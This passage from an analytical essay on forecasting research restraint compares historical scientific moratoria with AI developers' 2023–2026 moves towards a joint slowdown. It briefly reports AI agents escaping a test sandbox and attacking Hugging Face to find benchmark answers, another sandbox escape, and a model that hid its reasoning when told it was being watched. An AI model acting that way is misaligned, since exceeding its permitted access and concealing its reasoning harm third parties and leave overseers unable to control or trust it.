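Having a common funder is a somewhat better predictor of whether scientists will agree to restrain their research. The NIH was a major supporter of molecular biology and also gave grants to some European laboratories, and the American government had funded both of the leading flu groups. Neither of the failed attempts at restraint had a common funder. But American physicists succeeded without one in 1940, when journal editors enforced the agreement.

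In the successful cases, scientists had less to lose by waiting, at least those whose cooperation mattered most. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished the experiments that caused the controversy. Breit told journal editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. But the March 1939 plan protected priority in much the same way, and Joliot still refused it.

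In all five decided attempts, the outcome matched whether the people best placed to break the agreement had helped make it. Three agreements held. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had joined the plasmids, signed the 1974 appeal, and Fouchier and Kawaoka signed the pause. By summer 1940, Fermi was working with Breit, and wartime secrecy already bound the French physicists. The other two attempts failed. In 1939, Joliot received a finished proposal from across the Atlantic, and in 2015 nobody drafting the statements had any particular reason to consult He.

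This sign is suspect because it was found by looking at the outcomes first. It is also close to a restatement of success, since getting everyone likely to break an agreement to join it is most of the problem. Using the sign also requires knowing who those people are, which was easy when only a few laboratories could do the work, but few would have named He Jiankui as one of them in 2015. For mirror life, the sign suggests that restraint will continue for now, but the people able to build a mirror cell in ten years may not be the ones who signed in 2024.

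### Small communities with common funders

A forecaster might still have good reasons to prefer small communities with a common funder. Their members are few enough to list and question individually. If one agency pays for most of the work, or a handful of editors decide what gets published, the forecaster can concentrate on what those people will do. In January 2012, there were very few people to watch. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reported that Paul Keim, who chaired the biosecurity board, promoted the pause in H5N1 research together with Fouchier and Kawaoka. Funders can also change researchers' incentives quickly by refusing grants to anyone who breaks the rules.

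In a small group, however, individual quirks don't average out. Suppose an agreement needs all five of the laboratories in a field, and each has an independent 90% chance of joining. The agreement then has a 59% chance of succeeding, but only a 33% chance if each laboratory's true chance of joining is 80%. Few people could tell whether a colleague's laboratory was 90% or 80% likely to join, so even someone who knew every member could forecast the group's decision only roughly.

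In 1939 the outcome depended on one such person, and apparently on small accidents. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. The French had probably also seen an American news release that wrongly described the group's discovery as confirming earlier work in Washington.

A common funder may not make agreements easier to forecast, because someone then has to predict what the funder will do. The American government's fission committee had the authority to act on secrecy in 1940 and did almost nothing. Small groups also tend to settle matters in private, so their agreements may be easier for members to forecast but harder for everyone else. Once a method becomes cheap, as CRISPR did, people outside the community that signed an agreement can also do the work.

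### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Participants' memories make these histories seem more clear-cut than they were. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls telling Joliot in a February 1939 letter that he personally thought nothing should be published if fission released neutrons. The letter contains no such statement. In it, Szilard describes a discussion that had reached no conclusion and asks for Joliot's opinion. Joliot's decision to wait for a cable is understandable given the letter, but someone who had read only the memoir would think he had ignored a clear request.

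Accounts also differ on why the plan failed. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account, attributes Joliot's refusal to one letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined. In its cable, Joliot's group blamed a news agency, and two weeks later Joliot cited articles in the scientific and general press. The Smyth Report also dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, whereas Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The difference matters to a forecaster looking for triggers, because the invasion of France could have prompted a proposal made in June but not one made in April.

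Five histories could prove very little, even with perfect records. Three of the five decided attempts held. If they were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. If a researcher tossed a coin for each attempt to decide whether it showed a given sign, that sign would separate the successes from the failures perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in 16. Someone who tried ten unrelated signs of this kind would have a 48% chance of finding at least one that separated them perfectly. The one real sign that fits the five attempts would also stop fitting if genome editing were counted as a success on the grounds that the norm survived.

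These cases are also not a random sample. They are famous because someone made a serious attempt and the stakes were high. Szilard's 1935 proposal was another call for restraint, and it failed completely, but it usually appears only as the start of the fission story. Nobody knows how many similar unanswered letters are in other archives. If there were 20 for every famous case, the base rate of success for a new call would be far lower than three in five.

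For a better test, researchers could search journals and archives for every occasion on which scientists asked their peers to stop or withhold work. They would record who could have broken each agreement and whether those people had joined, and only then look up the outcomes. Private appeals, such as the one that began the 1939 plan, would still be hard to find.

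## Moves to slow frontier AI since 2023 and what forecasters expected

The attempt to slow frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) has no outcome yet, so a forecaster can still define success without knowing the result. Here, success means that at least two leading developers bind themselves to the same checkable limit on frontier development. This had not happened as of early December 2026.

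### What would count

"Leading developers" here means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. A developer binds itself if it accepts a limit for a stated period, or until a stated condition is met, and could not ignore the limit without breaking a public promise, a contract or the law. The limit must be the same for each developer, so promises that let each company choose its own don't count. It is checkable if outsiders can find out whether a company has crossed it. It must also restrict the development of new models, not only their release.

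*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what such a limit might look like. Companies would log everything they use their chips for and disclose what share goes to making models more capable. In the paper's example, this share is 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat under the basic version, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If two leading developers promised to stay below 20% and let auditors check, the event would have happened.

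Statements of support, requests to governments and pauses by a single company don't count as the event being forecast. All three have happened since 2023, so a forecaster who counted them could claim that almost any forecast had come true.

### From the pause letter to the summer of 2026

In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, quoted this in an open letter, replied that the time had come, and asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and thousands of others signed, but no leading developer paused in response, and Musk launched xAI that July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026),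 still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

Companies made safety promises instead. The promise closest to the event came in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies agreed to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. But each company chose its own thresholds, so there was no shared limit.

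In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, this time calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it. Prominent AI scientists signed, but the heads of the leading developers did not.

Company leaders' positions were changing by then, though not obviously towards a joint limit. In January 2026, Amodei proposed transparency laws and other modest rules, which Quartz described as designed to buy time rather than freeze progress. In June, OpenAI called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Anthropic had also offered to slow down if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the critical newsletter Tech Trenches. That condition is a threshold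 of 100% in Granovetter's terms, like Joliot's in 1939.

### The Hugging Face incident and the July statement

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had found and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and had concluded that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts more than 17,000 individual actions over one weekend.

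On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the request, which did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

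Some signatories doubted that anyone should slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, mainly wanted everyone to know that others also saw a possible need to coordinate. A forecaster who counted all 1,134 signatories as willing to slow down would therefore have overestimated how many were.

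The list later grew to 1,386 names, so 82% of the signatories had signed by launch, before the list was public, though the organisers may have shown them names privately. The incident may also have mattered less than its timing suggests, because the signatories wrote about AI that automates AI research and did not mention the breach, and the organisers may have started collecting names before the breach became public.

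### Nine hours in September

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The next day, Siegler (2026) described the AI race as "sort of paused" in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, but noted that no formal agreement existed. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test frontier models, and other AI leaders had endorsed the proposal.

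On 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress, citing AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face incident. He said every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that progress should slow and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk also agreed. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted endorsements from the four biggest laboratories within nine hours.

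The agreement was not universal. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. President Trump rejected guardrails within days, saying AI needed only a strong and smart president. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists his opposition, profit and competition from China among the obstacles.

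Later that month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

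The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These promises are shared and fairly easy to check, but a company could keep all of them and still develop models as fast as it liked.

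### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's common limits

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and repeated that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He denied that an incident had prompted the delay.

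The six-week training delay may slow Anthropic less than it sounds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company working at twice its old speed that loses six weeks in a year still makes as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks. Smaller research projects also continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time.

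Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October, five weeks before the headlines. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the newsletter still argues that there was some delay.

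OpenAI's latest proposal is closer to the event in form. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they had better ways to monitor their models. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models read text in pieces called tokens. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, then

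log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower scores mean better predictions. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their scores. Suppose two models each give the next word a 25% probability. The first treats the word as one token and scores 1.39. The second splits it into two tokens, giving each a 50% probability, and scores an average of 0.69 per token. They predict the word equally well, but a limit of 1.0 would stop only the second.

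Companies could avoid this problem by measuring predictions per character of an agreed text, but they would also have to keep that text out of their training data. This would make a common limit possible, though two companies could not simply adopt the same number today.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei also wants to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He would let a government agency set the thresholds and offers no figures, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI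 and Anthropic now largely agree on the kind of limit they want, but neither has accepted one that binds both companies.

| Date in 2026 | Move | Who | Why it isn't the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsement | A request to government |
| September | Promise to admit outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Provides access but sets no limit |
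| September | Pause in training and testing | OpenAI | One company |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies | Requires audits and controls, with no limit on development |
| 22 and 30 November | Proposed common limits | OpenAI | No figure and no second company bound by it |
| 30 November | Delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic | One company, which decides when to resume |

Access for evaluators is the closest thing to a shared commitment that has taken effect, but the companies have given less than they promised. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are not getting full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

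### Who saw it coming

In February 2023, OpenAI described almost exactly the kind of agreement its leaders now propose. But it said only that such an agreement might be important "at some point", so its remark could not have been wrong about the timing.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, was more specific. Evidence that an advanced AI system is working against its developer leaks to the public in October 2027. In one ending the leading American company then slows down, and in the other it races on. The writers anticipated that alarming behaviour by a company's own AI could put a slowdown on the agenda, though this happened 15 months earlier than in their story. Because they published both endings, neither outcome would have counted against them. They also did not describe rival companies voluntarily agreeing on a limit.

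Tech Trenches made a riskier prediction in June 2026. It said that Anthropic's offer to slow down if all its rivals did was "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of them would always refuse. No such agreement has been reached so far, which fits the prediction. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, it delayed training on its own within months, so anyone who took the prediction to rule that out would have been wrong.

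These are statements in essays, without probabilities, so nobody can give them a Brier score. Suppose instead that a question platform had asked on 1 July 2026 whether AI developers would "slow down" by the end of November. The answer would have depended on the small print:

- At least two heads of leading developers publicly support a slower pace: yes, by 12 September.
- At least one leading developer pauses or delays some training for safety reasons: yes, by August.
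- At least two leading developers bind themselves to the same checkable limit: no.

A forecaster can use the record itself as a baseline for the third question. From April 2023 to June 2026 there were 39 months without the event. If every monthly probability seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that the event happens in the next 5 months is

5 / (39 + 5 + 1) ≈ 11%

This forecast scores 0.01 and requires no knowledge of AI companies. Predicting both the sudden public support and the absence of a binding agreement would have been harder.

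Asking the company heads in advance might not have helped forecasters. Amodei wrote in September that he had become convinced over the previous few months that AI progress had to slow. If his account is accurate, an honest answer from him in January would have misled a forecaster, just as the physicist Ernest Lawrence's views on censorship would have at the end of 1939.

### A cascade, a common shock or talk

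The September endorsements look like a cascade because they came in quick succession. At least one commitment seems to have led to another, since Altman's promise on evaluators was a direct response to Amodei's. Amodei also describes this kind of feedback in hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices.

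However, all the companies had just seen the same incident and the same acceleration in AI research. Anthropic had disclosed similar but less severe incidents of its own. Another common influence, according to ABC News, was an Anthropic researcher who resigned with a dire public warning shortly before the endorsements. Each leader might have called for slower progress that month even if the others had stayed silent.

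Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, but he gave up little by doing so, and even less because a rival had gone first. The steps that required greater sacrifice came separately and for different stated reasons. OpenAI stopped its training in September after an agent escaped. Anthropic says that no incident prompted its own delay, and has not presented it as a response to OpenAI's. Because the companies face similar risks, these two steps cannot show whether one made the other more likely.

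It is also uncertain how much slowing down hurts a company. OpenAI says that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic's shares, by contrast, rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's second essay, though some of that rise probably came from index funds that had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports Semafor editor Reed Albergotti's argument that slowing down would suit the companies anyway, because each new generation of models costs much more than the last. If he is right, a company might delay training even if it had no interest in a joint limit.

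Even if the companies want to agree to slow down, they also have a reason not to, because an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, whereas Amodei thought some forms of coordination would require government support.

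The moves so far look more like a common reaction to shared dangers, which a few leaders then encouraged in one another, than like a cascade of commitments. Two companies report having held back training, which goes beyond talk, but neither made its restraint conditional on the other's or accepted a limit the other could enforce.

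## Which indicators could show that an AI slowdown coalition is near its threshold

Two of the five leading developers would be enough to start a joint limit on frontier AI. Whether others then joined would depend on their thresholds, meaning how many rivals each needed to accept the limit first. If the five companies' thresholds were one, one, two, three and four, none would move alone. But if the first two signed together, the third would follow, then the fourth and the fifth. If the third company needed three rivals instead of two, the coalition would stop at two members.

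A useful indicator would help show whether any two companies could meet each other's conditions, or whether such a pair would lead the other companies to join.

### Too few companies for a curve

The share of leading developers that have accepted a common limit can only be 0%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and it has been 0% in every month since March 2023. A constant series has zero variance, and its autocorrelation is undefined because it is calculated by dividing by the variance. Rising variance and autocorrelation, the usual signs of slowing recovery, therefore can't appear until the first two companies join, which is the event they were supposed to predict.

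With so few companies, it makes more sense for a forecaster to follow each one separately than to count something that changes more often, such as public statements in favour of slowing down. That count would jump after every alarming incident, and one chief executive who speaks often could double it. When a company acts, the forecaster can ask whether a company with no intention of joining would have done the same.

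### Cheap and costly signals

Suppose 90% of companies that are ready to accept a joint limit would publicly support a slower pace, but so would 60% of companies that aren't ready. Public support then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If 30% of the ready companies would let an outside auditor publish any breach, compared with 10% of the others, that signal is rarer but has a likelihood ratio of 3.

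Delaying a model requires a greater sacrifice than endorsing an essay. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. However, Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt its sales.

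Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this far too short. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days from everyone. The difference may give a rough idea of how much more Anthropic would do if its rivals had to do the same. But proposing a law that may never pass also commits Anthropic to little.

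A company's delay, even a costly one, doesn't show that it would join a slowdown coalition. Zuckerberg used Meta's delay to argue against a joint slowdown, whereas Anthropic's leaders saw theirs as a reason for one. A forecaster who only counted delays would miss this difference.

Pressure on a company is different from its readiness to join a coalition. Pressure makes it harder for a company to do nothing, but the company can relieve it by hiring auditors, publishing an essay or pausing on its own. Pressure can also work against a coalition. For example, banks have financed much of the AI boom, and a slowdown could leave them with bad loans, according to Reuters' *Les leaders du secteur technologique, les directeurs généraux de Wall Street*.

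### "We will if they will"

A company's conditional commitments come closest to a direct statement of its threshold. Anthropic's have changed several times. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The version released that month dropped this commitment for cases where Anthropic had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). By June it was offering to slow down if every rival did. In the autumn it delayed training without waiting for its rivals.

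The February condition may help explain the autumn delay. In September, Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race. If so, it could wait without losing its lead. Since then, Google has released four Gemini 4 models and says the latest ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. If Anthropic's restraint depends on having a lead, it should be less willing to extend its delay in January. The policy concerned pauses for lack of safeguards, so it may not apply to this delay, but the prediction is easy to check.

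According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework in 2025 saying that it might loosen its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. In effect, OpenAI's threshold for loosening its precautions is one competitor. If every member of a coalition kept such a clause, a single breach could cause the coalition to collapse.

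These texts can mislead. A company can set a condition that it expects nobody to meet, so that it won't have to act, or it can change the condition later, as Anthropic did. A narrower condition would be a more promising sign. For example, if a company replaced "every rival" with the names of one or two, a forecaster could check whether those rivals had made a matching offer.

### The holdouts

Meta is the clearest holdout. Zuckerberg says each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports. He accepts that a company might pause over safety concerns, but expects demand to push companies towards safe models, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). On this view, four rivals slowing down would not be a reason for Meta to join them, and there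 is no obvious condition they could meet to change that.

Meta may be closer to a joint limit than that suggests. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) reports that on 23 November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said Zuckerberg had asked all AI laboratories, including Meta's own, to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of for models that improve themselves. The article adds that Wang's original warning about AI taking control of society contained no specific proposals. Zuckerberg's request is so far only an appeal, and nobody checks whether laboratories follow it. A promise to keep work on self-improving models below half of a company's computing power would have the same form as the limit Dean and Larsen describe, although their example allows only 20%.

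Google's position is harder to judge. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, and Google has kept releasing models while others delayed theirs. But those releases came from training runs Google had already finished, so they may show little about what limits it would accept on the next one.

Google and Meta could easily signal a change by signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and eight other AI companies joined six governments in signing it in November. Signatories promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that neither Google nor Meta had signed, but that the declaration remained open. A signature would be public and dated, but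 it would be modest evidence because the declaration doesn't limit development and has no clear means of enforcement.

### Why one refusal can outweigh a thousand signatures

By contrast, more than a thousand employees have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including some at the holdout companies. The signatories include Meta's chief scientist, its director of alignment and risk, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Seven weeks after it was published, Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown, so even senior signatures were a poor guide to Meta's position.

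Suppose that four companies will each accept a limit only if all five do, including Meta, and that Meta has a 10% chance of agreeing. The chance of a deal can't exceed 10%, however keen the other four are. Raising Meta's chance to 30% would raise that maximum to 30%. Another thousand signatures at the other companies wouldn't raise it unless they made Meta more likely to agree. But if two of the four came to require only each other's agreement, those two could make the first agreement without Meta.

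An employee gives up more by resigning than by signing. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives in a race towards AI that improves itself. More resignations like his would put pressure on both companies. They might also leave the companies less willing to slow down, because the employees who most wanted a slowdown would be gone.

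A list of signatories also can't replace a survey of developers, because it doesn't show how many people saw the statement and declined to sign. A survey could ask a random sample of employees at each company whether they would accept a particular limit if two named rivals did, although those employees wouldn't make the company's decision.

Two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez. Public opinion could affect the companies through Congress, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the new Team Human campaign is trying to turn it into demands for an international agreement. But people can say AI is moving too fast without giving anything up or changing their vote. The figure would be more informative if the survey had also asked what respondents would give up for a slower pace.

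### How much computing power the members hold

A company deciding whether to join will care more about how much of its competition would slow down than about how many rivals have signed. The share of frontier computing power that belongs to committed companies is a reasonable measure of this. It is currently 0%, because no company has accepted a common limit. The figure would be much higher if it included every company whose leader has praised a slower pace, but such statements don't commit a company to slowing down.

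The measure could also mislead once a limit existed. In Dean and Larsen's example, companies cut the share of their computing power used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%. If companies with 60% of all computing power did this, the total used for this work would fall by about 42%. But if they rented the freed chips to rivals, who used 66% of them to improve their own models, the total would fall by only 14%. A forecaster would need to know who was using the chips as well as who owned them.

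### Permission to coordinate

American antitrust law may stop willing companies from making an agreement. The Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their effects, such as those whose only purpose is to fix prices or restrict output. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

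The law firm Holland & Knight says a promise by rival companies to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction on output. If a court treated the agreement that way, the firm thinks a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. Companies would be safer legally if they invested in safety research together but each set its own timetable, though the coalition would then have no shared limit. Existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, give only partial protection.

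Anthropic and OpenAI promised within hours of each other to admit outside evaluators. A company can do that without coordinating with anyone, so the promises show little about how either company would handle a step that needs a lawyer's approval.

OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether an agreement would be legal. This is a better sign than another endorsement, because a company that never meant to sign would have less reason to ask, although it might want the legal doubt on record as an excuse. Written clearance from the government would be a stronger sign, but it would remove an obstacle without making any company willing to sign. If the companies got clearance and then signed nothing for six months, the law was probably not what had been stopping them.

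### Whether anyone could check

In their July statement, the employees said that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the frontier. Some of those tools now partly exist. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, whom he had earlier called the key to verifying any commitment. OpenAI has decided to publish its models' perplexity over time, even though this information is competitively sensitive. However, its chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently.

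Companies need verification tools because a promise to slow down if others do means little when nobody can tell whether the others have slowed down. OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Better verification could therefore bring companies closer to agreement even if none became more willing to make sacrifices.

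An auditor may be able to count chips accurately but not judge whether a model is safe enough for development to continue. OpenAI wants the first common threshold to depend on whether people can monitor a model. In testing, OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was being tested, according to Rodriguez. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading that reasoning. An auditor could therefore confirm that OpenAI had run the right test without knowing what the result meant.

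Companies can produce paperwork more easily than they can grant access. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a company couldn't game. Anthropic's 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts safety research and the company decides what qualifies. A trial would be more convincing if auditors could measure the same quantity at two companies, by the same method, and publish their margin of error.

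### Washington and Beijing

The American government could help a coalition by granting clearance or requiring a limit by law, and its signals conflict. President Trump has rejected guardrails but persuaded six companies to sign a voluntary accord. David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of trying to write rules that would burden its smaller competitors. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. Sacks is objecting to the regulation of small companies, which doesn't show how he would respond to an agreement between the largest ones.

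Republican votes for a limit on AI would be a better indicator than the number of Democratic bills, because introducing a bill takes little effort and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

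Two American companies could bind themselves to a slowdown without Chinese agreement, but that agreement could affect their willingness to do so. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers didn't slow down, a single 90-day wait could use up as much as half of a six-month lead.

The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei has described several possible agreements that would go further, according to ABC News. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible, while testing models before release would be harder and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. A hotline is a smaller step than even the ban, so a forecaster should not treat it as a sign that a speed limit is close.

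### A worked forecast

By the end of November 2026, 44 months had passed since the pause letter without a binding joint limit. By the same formula as before, the chance of the event in the next 12 months is

12 / (44 + 12 + 1) ≈ 21%

The odds are 12 to 45. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 36 to 45, a probability of 44%, while one with a ratio of 1.5 raises them to 18 to 45, or 29%.

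The starting figure depends heavily on when the count begins:

| Count begins after | Months without the event | Chance in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding, December 2015 | 131 | 8% |
| The pause letter, March 2023 | 44 | 21% |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 4 | 71% |

Nobody was seriously proposing a joint limit in 2016, so the first row includes years that aren't very relevant. The last row uses only four months of data, so its result comes almost entirely from the formula's assumption that every monthly probability was equally likely at the start.

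That assumption is hard to defend even for the middle row. It implies that in March 2023 there was a 92% chance of a binding agreement within a year, which hardly anyone believed. To begin from a different figure, a forecaster can replace the 1 in the formula with a larger number. Using 48 gives a 20% chance for the first year, and the chance after 44 months without the event is then

12 / (44 + 12 + 48) ≈ 12%

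A sign with a ratio of 3 raises this to only 28%.

Forecasters can multiply the ratios of two signs only if the second sign is just as informative to someone who already knows about the first. In that case, two signs with a ratio of 3 each multiply the odds by 9 and raise a forecast of 21% to 71%. Altman's promise to admit evaluators was a direct response to Amodei's, so it added less than it would have on its own. If a second sign would have followed the first anyway, its ratio is close to 1, and the forecast stays at the 44% it reached after the first sign. If the second sign keeps a ratio of 1.5, the forecast rises to 55%.

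Since the summer, two companies have held back training, and both now propose similar limits. These changes are some evidence that a coalition is closer, but they have common causes, so it seems safer to treat them as one sign. With a combined likelihood ratio between 2 and 3 and the more cautious starting probability of 12%, the chance of a binding joint limit by the end of November 2027 is about 21% to 28%. The ratio is a judgement, because there is no set of earlier AI coalitions to estimate it from.

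### Signs to register in advance

A forecaster who chooses indicators after the outcome is known will always find some that fit. Forecasters could record the following indicators in December 2026, preferably in a sealed copy, because companies that read the list could stage some of them.

| Sign | Deadline | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic extends its training delay under criteria that outsiders can check | 31 January 2027 | Training starts without published criteria, or evaluators can't confirm the dates |
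| Google or Meta says which rivals' commitments would lead it to accept a limit | 31 March 2027 | It signs general declarations but still insists that each company decide alone |
| A developer offers to accept a specific limit if one or two named rivals do | 30 June 2027 | It keeps the right to resume whenever it chooses, or the named rivals refuse |
| Auditors measure the same quantity at two companies and publish their margin of error | 30 June 2027 | The companies restrict access, or different methods give conflicting results |
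| The government clears an agreement that limits development | 30 September 2027 | The clearance covers only safety research, or nobody has used it six months later |
| The United States and China agree to test models before release | 30 November 2027 | They agree only to report incidents, or provide no way to check the tests |

For each sign, the forecaster should also write down how likely it is to appear if a binding limit is coming and how likely if one isn't. The White House accord offers an early test, because its six signatories are due to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Suppose the chance that all six meet the deadline is 90% if a binding limit is coming within a year and 75% if it isn't. Meeting it would then raise a 21% forecast to only 24%, while missing it would lower the forecast to about 10%.
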